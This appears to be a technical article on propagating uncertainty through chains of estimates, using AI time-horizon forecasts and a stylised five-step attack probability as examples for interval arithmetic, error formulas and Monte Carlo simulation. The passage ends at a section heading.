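# Propagating uncertainty through chains of estimates in AI forecasts and risk bounds

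## Chains of estimates and the two examples used throughout

Propagation of uncertainty is the branch of statistics that works out how uncertainty about the numbers in a calculation leads to uncertainty about its result. It developed around laboratory measurement. A physicist who divides a voltage by a current to get a resistance knows each reading only to within some error, and both errors affect the resistance.

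Many forecasts and risk figures about artificial intelligence come from a chain of estimates, which is a calculation whose result depends on several separately estimated quantities. For example, a forecast of when AI systems will manage a two-month software project can combine a starting level of ability, the level required and a rate of progress. The chance of a damaging cyberattack can be estimated by multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to it. The estimated quantities are the inputs, and the result is the output. The main difference from laboratory calculations is that an input, such as the chance that an attacker gets past a given defence, may rest on the judgement of a few experts instead of an instrument with a known error, such as a voltmeter.

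The simplest way to calculate a chain of estimates is to use one best guess for each input. For example, multiplying a doubling time of 5 months by 4 doublings gives 20 months. A forecaster who knew the doubling time to within a day would get the same answer as one who found anything from 3 to 7 months believable, so the answer doesn't show how uncertain the input was. Errors in the inputs also won't necessarily cancel. If two inputs to a product are each half their correct value, the product is a quarter of its correct value.

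### Intervals and distributions

An interval gives the lowest and highest values a quantity could take. An interval of 10 to 40 hours, for example, doesn't show which values in between are more likely. A probability distribution does, by spreading a total probability of 1 over the possible values. A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of the probability lies, so 20% lies below the 20th percentile. The median is the 50th percentile. A 90% range runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so unlike an interval, it leaves a 10% chance that the true value is outside it.

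A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting, illustrates these terms. In January 2026, she predicted the length of the software tasks that the best AI system would complete half the time at the end of that year, measured in the hours a human engineer would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median as 24 hours, her 20th percentile as about 15 and her 80th as about 40. The span from 15 to 40 hours is therefore a 60% range. A reader who mistook it for a 90% range would think she was much more confident than she was.

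Cotra's high estimate of 40 hours is 16 hours above her median of 24, but her low estimate of 15 is only 9 hours below it. The ratios are nearly even, since 24 is 1.6 times 15 and 40 is about 1.7 times 24. This pattern fits a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a positive quantity follows a bell curve. It suits quantities that people know to within a factor, such as "double or half", better than to within a fixed number of hours. If Cotra's forecast was roughly lognormal, her 90% range ran from about 9 to about 63 hours.

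The mean is the average of all possible values, each weighted by its probability. In a lognormal distribution, the long upper tail puts the mean above the median, and the gap grows as the distribution widens. A lognormal quantity with a median of 20 hours and a 90% range of 10 to 40 hours has a mean of about 22 hours. If the median stays the same and the range widens to 2 to 200 hours, the mean rises to about 53 hours. "Best guess" is therefore ambiguous when a distribution is wide, and it helps to find out whether an author means the median or the mean. Someone who thinks a step's chance of success is either 0.1 or 0.4, and considers the two equally likely, should use the mean, 0.25, as the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

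### The timeline example

The first example is a forecast of how many months will pass before AI systems reach a target time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, proposed the version with a 50% success rate.

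METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, explains how METR measures time horizons. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it. The AI system then attempts each task six times independently. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon thus describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the AI system usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and researchers dispute how well the figure applies to ordinary work.

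The doubling time is the number of months in which the longest time horizon of any system doubles. If it stays constant, the time to reach a target is

months until target = doubling time × log2(target horizon / current horizon)

where log2, the logarithm to base 2, counts doublings. Going from 20 hours to 320 takes four of them: 40, 80, 160, 320.

| Input | Lowest | Best guess | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
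| Doubling time (months) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Current horizon (hours) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Target horizon (hours) | 160 | 320 | 640 |

The best guesses give 4 doublings of 5 months each, or 20 months. Varying the doubling time while keeping both horizons at their best guesses gives a range of 12 to 28 months.

These numbers are chosen for illustration and are round enough to check by hand, but they are realistic in size. Ziegler and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. In January, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) reported three doubling times, depending on where the trend line starts: 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. These are about 6.5, 4.3 and 2.9 months, almost exactly the spread in the table.

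The current horizon is harder to estimate. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, Cotra cites a METR estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions, if its assumptions hold.) She does not take the 12 hours literally, because the test contains few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those are guesses. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models of late 2026. He inferred it from an index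 of general capability, without a direct test on long tasks. Naam reproduces this estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, but argues that such figures badly overstate performance on real research work.

An interval of 10 to 40 hours is therefore plausible and, if anything, too narrow. Its upper end is 4 times its lower end, while the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone is more than 12 times its lower end.

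The target is a different kind of input, because it can't be settled by measuring today's systems. It could be 160 hours, which is four weeks of work at 40 hours a week, or 640 hours, which is sixteen weeks. The choice depends on what the forecaster thinks a system must be able to do before some consequence follows.

### The risk example

The second example is a probability. Five steps must all succeed for some harm to occur. One can picture an attacker who has to find a weakness in a network, get in, gain wider access, reach the system that matters and do the damage before anyone reacts. Each step has a probability of 0.1 to 0.4, with a best guess of 0.2, given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. That condition lets one multiply the five probabilities whether or not the steps are independent. The best guesses give

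0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,100. These figures too are stipulations, and they describe no actual attack.

The layout follows a common practice in risk analysis. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modeling into building scenarios, which trace the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They complain that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stop at measuring what an AI model can do. They treat a capability score as an input to a risk model. Estimating the probability of harm from that score also requires knowing who might misuse the AI model, against which targets and by what route.

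### Different ways of being unsure

The risk example contains two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance variation. Even someone who knew that a step succeeds exactly 20% of the time could not predict whether the next attempt would succeed. The second is uncertainty about the probability itself. The interval from 0.1 to 0.4 expresses this uncertainty, and more evidence could narrow it. Touzet and colleagues call this second kind epistemic uncertainty, the usual technical name, and think it dominates in AI. They point to the short historical record, outside researchers' lack of access to the models, and a training process that leaves even developers without a blueprint of how a model works.

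In practice the two are easy to confuse. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who picks one of these tasks without knowing which one it is may reasonably put the chance of success near 50%. For about two thirds of the tasks, that figure mostly reflects the person's ignorance, and checking earlier attempts would move it close to 0% or 100%. On the remaining tasks, the outcome varies between attempts.

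Lack of knowledge takes two forms. Parameter uncertainty is not knowing the values of a given model's inputs, which the intervals in both examples express. Structural uncertainty is not knowing whether the model's form is right. The timeline formula assumes a constant doubling time, and there is some reason to doubt that. In November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on an internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index does not measure time horizons in hours of human work, and the finding covers only one company. But if the growth of time horizons sped up in the same way, the doubling time would shrink over the forecast period, and no single value between 3 and 7 months would describe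 it.

The formula also treats every doubling as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and found that difficulty is almost flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and close to linear elsewhere. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is then much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. The timeline example starts well above the flat stretch, so this affects it little. It would matter more for a forecast that fitted a doubling time to the early years and carried it forward.

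The structure of the risk example is also uncertain. The attack might need an unlisted sixth step, which would make 0.00032 too high, or there might be a second route to the same harm, which would make it too low. Widening the five intervals does not account for either possibility.

### What to ask of a published range

A published range covers only the sources of uncertainty included in its calculation. For example, METR estimates a doubling time since 2023 of 130.8 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. METR gets such intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data and redoing the estimate on each. It resamples the groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the individual attempts. The interval therefore indicates how far the estimate might move with a fresh set of similar tasks.

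One thing the calculation held fixed was the starting year. METR's own estimates are 196.5 days for the trend since 2019 and 88.6 days for the trend since 2024, and both fall outside the interval of 107 to 161 days. The choice of starting year therefore changes the result more than the resampling does.

The human working times are another fixed input. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few human attempts and others had no successful one. Adding that uncertainty widened the confidence intervals of the time horizons by 14%, while the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The exact percentages deserve some caution because they come from a blog author's reanalysis with code written almost entirely by AI. The pattern makes sense,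 though, because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate doesn't change. In the timeline example, an error in the human times therefore affects the current horizon much more than the doubling time.

The remaining question is what correlation the calculation assumes between inputs, that is, whether learning that one input is high should change what we expect of another. In the same reanalysis, an error common to all the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, far more than the 14% widening. In the risk example, an attacker more skilled than expected would make several steps more likely at once. Touzet and colleagues note that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to neglect such dependencies. If a published range comes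 with no statement about correlation, the reader should check whether the calculation drew each input independently.

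## Interval propagation

Interval propagation computes the lowest and highest values an output could have from the lowest and highest values of each input. The usual tool is interval arithmetic, which adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides intervals as if they were single numbers. The mathematician Ramon Moore developed it to track rounding errors in computer calculations. Hansen (2001), in *Publications Related to Early Interval Work of R. E. Moore*, dates Moore's idea to the spring of 1958 and his book *Interval Analysis* to 1966.

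### The rules

Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, derives the rules of interval arithmetic from elementary facts about inequalities. For example, if x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d, then x + y can't exceed b + d.

| Operation | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | a + c | b + d |
| x − y | a − d | b − c |
| x × y | smallest of ac, ad, bc, bd | largest of ac, ad, bc, bd |
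| x / y (if y can't be zero) | smallest of a/c, a/d, b/c, b/d | largest of a/c, a/d, b/c, b/d |

Subtraction pairs opposite bounds because x − y is smallest when x is lowest and y is highest. Multiplication requires checking all four products of the bounds because multiplying by a negative number reverses their order. For example, if x is between 2 and 4 and y is between −3 and 2, the four products are −6, 4, −12 and 8, so x × y lies between −12 and 8. When all the bounds are positive, the lowest product comes from the two lower bounds and the highest from the two upper bounds.

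As long as the true inputs are inside their intervals, the true output is inside the computed interval. This guarantee holds after rounding only if the lower end is rounded down and the upper end is rounded up.

### The two examples

In the timeline example, the ratio of the target horizon to the current horizon lies between 160/40 = 4 and 640/10 = 64, which means 2 to 6 doublings. Each doubling takes 3 to 7 months, so the forecast runs from 3 × 2 = 6 months to 7 × 6 = 42 months.

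If a formula only rises or only falls as each input increases, one need only evaluate it twice, at the combinations of endpoints that give the lowest and highest outputs. These combinations are called corners because the possible inputs form a box. The time to the target rises with the doubling time and the target horizon and falls with the current horizon. The low corner is therefore a doubling time of 3 months, a target horizon of 160 hours and a current horizon of 40 hours, and the high corner is 7 months, 640 hours and 10 hours. These again give 6 and 42 months.

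The shortcut is safe only after checking which direction each input moves the output. Suppose the current horizon could be as high as 320 hours. The lowest number of doublings would then be −1, meaning that AI systems had already passed a target of 160 hours. A longer doubling time would put that moment further in the past, so the highest doubling time would give the lowest output, −7 months. Using 3 months for the low corner would give −3 months instead. The multiplication rule avoids this mistake because it includes all four products.

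The risk example is simpler because the output rises with each of the five probabilities. Its interval runs from 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 to 0.4⁵ = 0.01024, or from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 98. Each end differs from the best guess of 0.00032 by a factor of 32.

The upper end of the timeline interval is 7 times its lower end, while for the risk interval the ratio is 1,024. Each horizon and each probability has the same ratio of 4, so the difference comes from how the formulas combine them. A factor of 4 in a horizon adds two doublings because the timeline formula takes a logarithm, while the five factors of 4 in the risk example multiply to 1,024.

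The guarantee also depends on the formula being right. Moore recalls a physicist who distrusted his computer's results and blamed rounding errors. They repeated the calculation in interval arithmetic and found that rounding had changed no result by more than one unit in the sixth decimal place. The fault was an inadequate mathematical description of the physical process. Similarly, the interval of 6 to 42 months holds only if the doubling time stays constant.

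### When an input appears twice

Interval arithmetic gives an interval that contains every possible value of the result, but the interval can be far too wide. Suppose AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, and a forecaster wants to know the share due to algorithms. If x is the yearly gain from algorithms and y the yearly gain from computing power, in the same units, the share is x/(x + y). If x and y each lie between 1 and 3, their sum lies between 2 and 6. Dividing the interval for x by the interval for the sum gives a share between 1/6 and 3/2, even though a share can't exceed 1.

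The 3/2 comes from using x = 3 in the numerator and x = 1 in the denominator. The rules treat an input that appears twice as two separate inputs, which is called the dependency problem. The share rises with x and falls with y, so its true range runs from 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4 to 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, give an extreme case in which x lies between 2 and 5 and the subtraction rule puts x − x between −3 and 3, although the answer is always 0.

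Repeating an input in a formula does not make the interval too wide if every appearance of the input pushes the output in the same direction. If all five steps of the risk example had the same unknown probability p, the formula would be p × p × p × p × p, and the rules would still give the exact range, 0.00001 to 0.01024. The interval for x/(x + y) comes out too wide because a higher x raises both the numerator, which increases the output, and the denominator, which decreases it.

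The same calculation can therefore give different intervals depending on how one writes it. The timeline formula is equivalent to

months until target = doubling time × log2(target horizon) − doubling time × log2(current horizon)

but the doubling time now appears twice, with opposite effects. Applied to this version, the rules give an interval from about −15 to 55 months instead of 6 to 42. A spreadsheet that computes the two terms in separate cells and then subtracts them would produce this error without any visible sign of it.

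Long chains make the problem worse. If each of two stages makes the interval 5 times too wide, the final interval tends to be about 25 times too wide. Stolfi and de Figueiredo iterate a function whose true values quickly settle near 0.559, but the computed intervals keep growing.

Intervals can also become wide without the dependency problem. Moore works through a sequence in which each number is 1 minus n times the number before it, where n counts the steps. His starting interval of 0.63 to 0.64 grows to −39.6 to 10.8 after seven steps, although the true value is about 0.112. No input appears twice. The interval widens because the steps multiply its width by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 7, a factor of 5,040 in total, and only a more precise starting value would help. When Moore runs the sequence backwards, each step divides the uncertainty instead, and a starting interval 0.01 wide shrinks to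 a width of about 0.000002.

### Ways to get a tighter interval

The cheapest remedy for the dependency problem is to rewrite the formula so that each input appears only once. *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact* does this for the share above, by dividing the numerator and the denominator by x:

x/(x + y) = 1/(1 + y/x)

Now y/x lies between 1/3 and 3, 1 + y/x lies between 4/3 and 4, and the share lies between 1/4 and 3/4, which is the true range. Moore proved that a formula gives the exact range if it uses only the four arithmetic operations on finite numbers, never divides by zero, and contains no input more than once, conditions Walster lists in *Moore's Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals*. The risk example meets these conditions. The timeline formula in its original form also contains a logarithm, but a logarithm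 always increases with its input, so the formula's interval is exact too.

When a formula can't be rewritten this way, one can split the input intervals into pieces, apply the rules to every combination of pieces and take the lowest and highest results. Moore notes that with enough pieces the bounds become as sharp as one likes. Splitting x and y in half makes four combinations and narrows the computed range for the share from [1/6, 3/2] to [1/5, 1]. With ten pieces each, or 100 combinations, the range is about [0.24, 0.79], close to the true [0.25, 0.75].

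The drawback is the number of combinations, which would reach 100,000 with ten pieces for each of five inputs. Comba and Stolfi, in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics*, also point out that an interval 1,000 times too wide will probably need about 1,000 pieces. This is because narrower inputs usually leave the result too wide by the same factor, so the excess shrinks only in proportion to the size of the pieces.

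Comba and Stolfi proposed affine arithmetic in 1993 as an alternative to ordinary interval arithmetic. It writes each quantity as a central value plus error terms, and quantities with a common source of error share an error term. Their test case is x(10 − x), where x lies between 4 and 6. Ordinary interval arithmetic puts both factors between 4 and 6 and the product between 16 and 36, a range 20 times as wide as the true one, which is 24 to 25.

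In affine arithmetic, x becomes 5 + e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and 10 − x becomes 5 − e. Multiplying them gives

(5 + e)(5 − e) = 25 − 5e + 5e − e² = 25 − e²

The two 5e terms cancel because they contain the same e. Affine arithmetic keeps only constant multiples of the error terms, so it replaces −e² with a new error term between −1 and 1. The result is 24 to 26, which is slightly too wide but much narrower than 16 to 36.

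This replacement widens the result only slightly when the inputs are narrow, because the square of a small error is very small. The effect is larger with the wide inputs common in AI forecasting. For two steps of the risk example, with each probability written as 0.25 plus or minus 0.15, affine multiplication puts the product between −0.035 and 0.16, even though a probability can't be negative. The ordinary rules give the exact range, 0.01 to 0.16. Affine arithmetic is useful when errors partly cancel, which doesn't happen in either example.

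The last remedy is direct optimisation, which means searching the box of possible inputs for the lowest and highest outputs. If the formula only rises or only falls in each input, the corner shortcut is enough. Otherwise it isn't. For example, x(10 − x) equals 24 at both x = 4 and x = 6 but reaches 25 at x = 5. A numerical search can find such interior points and can also use known limits on combinations of inputs. If the forecaster knew that x + y was at least 5, the share due to algorithms would have to lie between 2/5 and 3/5. However, a search may stop at a local maximum below the true one, which makes the reported interval too narrow. In a safety bound, this is a more dangerous error than excess width.

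### When the inputs are 90% ranges

The rules so far assume that every input lies within its interval. Forecasters seldom have such firm limits and more often have 90% ranges. They can apply the same rules to the ends of those ranges, but the result isn't necessarily a 90% range. In 1968 Moore discussed a frequent suggestion to build a probabilistic version of interval arithmetic. He thought the great difficulty was saying precisely in what sense a computed interval contains the true result with a certain probability, and what that probability is.

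Suppose a forecast has five inputs, each with a 90% range. Each range has a 10% chance of missing the true value of its input. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of these chances, or 50%, so the probability that all five ranges contain their true values is at least 50%, however the inputs are correlated. If the inputs are independent, this probability is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

| Number of 90% ranges | All hold, under any correlation | All hold, if independent |
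|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | at least 70% | 73% |
| 5 | at least 50% | 59% |
| 10 | no guarantee | 35% |

The minimum of 50% applies when no two ranges ever miss in the same case. If all five always miss together, they all hold 90% of the time. With five narrower 60% ranges, like the one from Cotra's forecast, the guaranteed minimum is zero, and independent inputs would all lie inside their ranges only 8% of the time.

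These percentages describe the inputs, and the output lies inside its own interval more often. It must be inside when all five inputs are inside their ranges, but it can also be inside when an input is not. Suppose one step of the risk example has a true probability of 0.5, well above its range, and the other four are at 0.2. The product is 0.0008, less than a tenth of the upper limit of 0.01024. For the product to exceed that limit, the other four probabilities would need a geometric mean above about 0.38, close to the top of their ranges. This seldom happens with independent inputs, so the output lies inside its interval far more than 59% of the time.

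If five 90% input ranges are accurate, an interval computed from their ends contains the output at least 50% of the time, however the inputs are correlated. It is not a worst-case bound or, in general, a 90% range.

A forecaster who wants the final interval to have at least a 90% chance of containing the true value can start with wider input ranges. Each of five 98% ranges has a 2% chance of missing its true value, so the chance that any of them misses is at most 10%. This makes the final interval much wider. If the five probabilities in the risk example are lognormally distributed, each with a 90% range of 0.1 to 0.4, their 98% ranges run from about 0.075 to 0.53. The output interval then runs from about 0.0000024 to 0.043, with an upper end about 18,000 times the lower end.

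## Error formulas and Monte Carlo simulation

Interval propagation puts the timeline example between 6 and 42 months. To find which of those values are more likely, a forecaster has to give each input a probability distribution and work out the distribution of the output. Metrology, the science of measurement, has two standard ways to do this. One is an error formula, given in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology better known as the GUM. The other is Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws all the inputs at random and computes the output. Its reference text is OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the International Organization of Legal Metrology's edition of a GUM supplement with the same main title.

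Both methods need a measure of spread. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), the 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

From here on, we treat the intervals in both examples as 90% ranges. We assume that the doubling time is normally distributed, the other inputs are lognormally distributed, and all inputs are independent.

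### The first-order formula

Close to the means of the inputs, a smooth formula behaves almost like a straight line in each input. If e1, e2 and so on are the distances of the inputs from their means, then

error in output ≈ c1 × e1 + c2 × e2 + …

where the slope c1 is the change in the output per unit change in the first input. Squaring the right-hand side gives terms such as c1² × e1² and cross terms such as 2 × c1 × c2 × e1 × e2. The average of e1² is the variance of the first input. The average of e1 × e2 is zero for independent inputs, because the positive and negative products balance. This leaves

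variance of output ≈ c1² × variance of input 1 + c2² × variance of input 2 + …

JCGM calls this the law of propagation of uncertainty. If the inputs are correlated, the formula includes cross terms. One can estimate the slopes without calculus by raising an input by one standard deviation, lowering it from its original value by the same amount, and taking half the difference between the two outputs as that input's contribution.

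In the timeline example, the horizons are easiest to measure in doublings. The range of 10 to 40 hours is one doubling either side of 20, so its standard deviation is 1/1.645, or 0.61 doublings. The target's standard deviation is also 0.61 doublings.

| Input | Standard deviation | Slope | Contribution (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 1.22 months | 4 | 4.9 |
| Current horizon | 0.61 doublings | −5 | 3.0 |
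| Target horizon | 0.61 doublings | 5 | 3.0 |

The squares of the contributions add up to about 42, so the formula gives a standard deviation of about 6.5 months. The exact value is 6.6 months, because the formula leaves out the small effect of the doubling time and the number of doublings both being off at once. The mean is 5 × 4 = 20 months, so if the output is roughly normal, its 90% range is 20 plus or minus 10.8, or about 9 to 31 months.

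### Why products go into logarithms

When the output is a product, the formula adds the squares of the inputs' relative standard deviations to get the square of the output's. This works well for laboratory errors of a few percent. In the risk example, each probability has a mean of about 0.22 and a standard deviation of 44% of that. The formula gives the product a mean of 0.0005 and a standard deviation about as large. A normal distribution with these values has a 90% range of −0.0003 to 0.0013, which includes negative probabilities.

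Taking logarithms removes the problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A sum is linear in its terms, so the formula for its variance is exact. The logarithms of the five probabilities are independent and normal, so their sum is also normal, and the product of the probabilities is exactly lognormal.

The 90% range of each probability runs from half its median to twice its median. Adding five equal variances multiplies the standard deviation by √5, or about 2.24, so the 90% range of the product runs from its median divided by 2^2.24, or about 4.7, to its median multiplied by the same factor. The product has a median of 0.00032 and a 90% range of about 0.00007 to 0.0015. Its mean, which is the chance that the next attack succeeds, is about 0.0005.

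### Why these ranges are narrower than the intervals

Interval propagation gave a factor of 32 either side of the best guess, compared with 4.7 here. The top of the interval requires all five probabilities to be at the top of their ranges. If they are independent, the chance that all five exceed their 95th percentiles is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. Usually some are high and others low, so they partly cancel. With n equally uncertain inputs, the factor grows as 2 to the power √n instead of 2 to the power n.

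Under these assumptions, the interval from 0.00001 to 0.01024 contains the true product in more than 99.9% of cases, and the interval from 6 to 42 months contains the true time in about 99%. Without assuming independence, five 90% ranges guaranteed only 50% coverage. The narrower ranges come from assuming independence and a particular distribution for each input, so they are justified only if the forecaster can defend those assumptions.

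### When the formula fails

The formula uses the slopes at the means, so it fails when the slopes change much within the range of the inputs. An extreme case is a peak, where the slope is zero, as with x(10 − x) at x = 5. If x has a mean of 5 and a 90% range of 4 to 6, the formula gives an output of 25 with no uncertainty. The true output has a mean of 24.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.5.

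Dividing by an uncertain quantity can be worse. Suppose a forecaster models the rate of AI progress as normally distributed, with a mean of 0.2 doublings per month and a standard deviation of 0.1. Four doublings then take 4/0.2 = 20 months, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 10 months. But about 2% of the distribution lies below zero, where the target is never reached, and rates just above zero give extremely long times. The quantity 4 divided by the rate actually has no mean or standard deviation. The formula also misses jumps at thresholds. If an attack works only once an AI system's ability passes some level, the slope is zero on both sides of that level.

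JCGM suggests adding higher-order terms when a formula curves strongly. OIML notes that this correction keeps only the leading extra terms and assumes normally distributed inputs. In doubtful cases, it recommends also running a Monte Carlo simulation and comparing the endpoints of its range with those from the formula. If they agree to the number of digits that matter, the formula is good enough for that problem and similar ones.

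### The Monte Carlo algorithm

Monte Carlo simulation needs no slopes. One chooses a number of runs, M, and draws a random value for every input in each run. Putting the M sets of inputs through the formula gives M outputs. Their average estimates the mean, and their standard deviation estimates the uncertainty. Sorting them from lowest to highest gives the percentiles. For the timeline example, the program is:

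```
repeat M times:
    doubling_time = normal(mean 5, sd 1.22)
    current = 20 * 2^normal(mean 0, sd 0.61)
    target = 320 * 2^normal(mean 0, sd 0.61)
    save doubling_time * log2(target / current)
sort the saved results
low end  = result number 0.05 * M
high end = result number 0.95 * M
```

With enough runs, the 90% range is about 10 to 32 months instead of 9 to 31. A slow doubling time adds more months when many doublings remain, which stretches the upper tail and compresses the lower one. The normal approximation is symmetric, so it misses this skew. The one-month shift hardly matters here, but the simulation includes it without any extra work.

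Programs like this need a check for impossible inputs. A doubling time drawn from a normal distribution with these values is negative about once in 50,000 draws. In the risk example, a probability drawn from a lognormal distribution exceeds 1 about once in 15,000 draws. Capping those probabilities at 1 barely changes the result when they are this rare.

### How many runs are enough

Random sampling adds error that shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The relative error is largest for rare outcomes. An outcome with a probability of 0.001 appears about 10 times in 10,000 runs, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, which is a relative error of about 32%. Reducing that to 10% takes about 100,000 runs, and reducing it to 1% takes about 10 million.

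Estimates of percentiles near the middle of the distribution stabilize after far fewer runs. In the risk example, 10,000 runs give the 95th percentile with a standard error of about 2%. OIML's recommended minimum works out to 100,000 runs for a 90% range. OIML expects a million runs to give the width of a 95% range to one or two significant digits in many cases. It also describes an adaptive procedure that adds batches of runs until the results vary by less than the required precision.

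Simulating no more than necessary also reduces error. Suppose a program draws the five probabilities and then simulates whether the attack succeeds. In 10,000 runs it will record about 5 successes, which gives the mean with a relative error of about 45%. Averaging the product of the five drawn probabilities instead gives the same mean with a relative error of about 1%.

The square-root rule for averages assumes that the output has a finite mean and variance. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found that the errors of experts' point forecasts appear to have very fat tails, meaning huge errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. Its simulations show that averages of samples from fat-tailed distributions may never converge. Percentiles still exist in such cases, so they are safer to report than a simulated mean.

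### Separating chance from lack of knowledge

Drawing a step's probability at random represents lack of knowledge, while drawing whether an attack succeeds represents chance. OIML's method covers only the distribution of an uncertain quantity, and OIML notes that there is no random physical process to simulate. Risk models often do include such a process. Nested simulation handles both kinds of uncertainty by drawing the probabilities in an outer loop and the outcomes in an inner loop.

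Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, all with the same unknown chance of success, and the question is how likely at least one success is. The program is:

```
repeat 1,000 times:            (lack of knowledge)
    draw the five probabilities; multiply them to get p
    repeat 1,000 times:        (chance)
        simulate a year of 1,000 attempts, each with chance p
    save the share of years with at least one success
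```

Each pass of the outer loop produces one probability, and these probabilities vary because p is uncertain. With the inputs of the risk example, their median is 27% and their 90% range is 7% to 78%. Their mean, 33%, is the right number for a bet on next year, but it doesn't show how much the estimate could change if p were better known. A security team that learned p exactly might end up at 7% or at 78%, and would probably act differently in the two cases.

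The inner loop should be long enough that its sampling error isn't mistaken for lack of knowledge. With 1,000 simulated years, a share of 27% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is small compared with a range of 7% to 78%. This example doesn't need the inner loop, because the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^1000. More complicated models, such as those where defenders react to earlier attacks, seldom have such a simple formula.

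A common mistake is to draw a new value of p for every attempt, which treats the forecaster's ignorance of p as luck that averages out over the year. The simulation then gives a 39% chance of at least one success, with no range around it. The error is much larger for bad years. The probability of five or more successes is about 0.7% when all attempts share the same p, but only about 0.02% when each attempt gets its own.

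### Choosing a distribution for a stated range

Experts often give a lowest value, a best guess and a highest value, and the analyst then has to choose a distribution. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* describes a common interview format in which analysts often treat the two bounds as percentiles of the expert's distribution. If nobody told the expert which percentiles to use, the bounds could be anything from firm limits to the ends of a 60% range.

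Even with firm limits, the standard deviation depends on the shape of the distribution. In JCGM's example, a temperature lies between 96 and 104 °C. The standard deviation is 2.3 °C for a uniform distribution, with every value equally likely, and 1.6 °C for a triangular one, which peaks in the middle and falls to zero at the limits.

The table compares four choices for the range of 0.1 to 0.4 in the risk example. A log-uniform distribution is uniform in the logarithm of the value, so values between 0.1 and 0.2 are as likely as values between 0.2 and 0.4.

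| Distribution of each probability | Median of product | Mean of product | 90% range of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, limits 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.0007 | 0.0010 | 0.00016 to 0.0027 |
| Triangular, same limits, peak at 0.2 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 to 0.0016 |
| Log-uniform, same limits | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.00007 to 0.0014 |
| Lognormal, 90% range 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.00007 to 0.0015 |

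The log-uniform and lognormal results are almost identical, even though the lognormal falls outside the range 10% of the time and the log-uniform never does. The uniform distribution gives a mean twice as high. It puts two thirds of its probability above the expert's best guess of 0.2 and is centered on 0.25, and this shift compounds when the five estimates are multiplied.

OIML recommends the uniform distribution when an analyst knows only a quantity's upper and lower limits. It bases this on the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution that adds the least information to what the analyst already has. The principle doesn't determine which distribution to use for a probability known only to within a factor, because a distribution uniform in the probability isn't uniform in its logarithm. An analyst with a best guess should at least check that the chosen distribution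 is centred on it.

### When experts' ranges are too narrow

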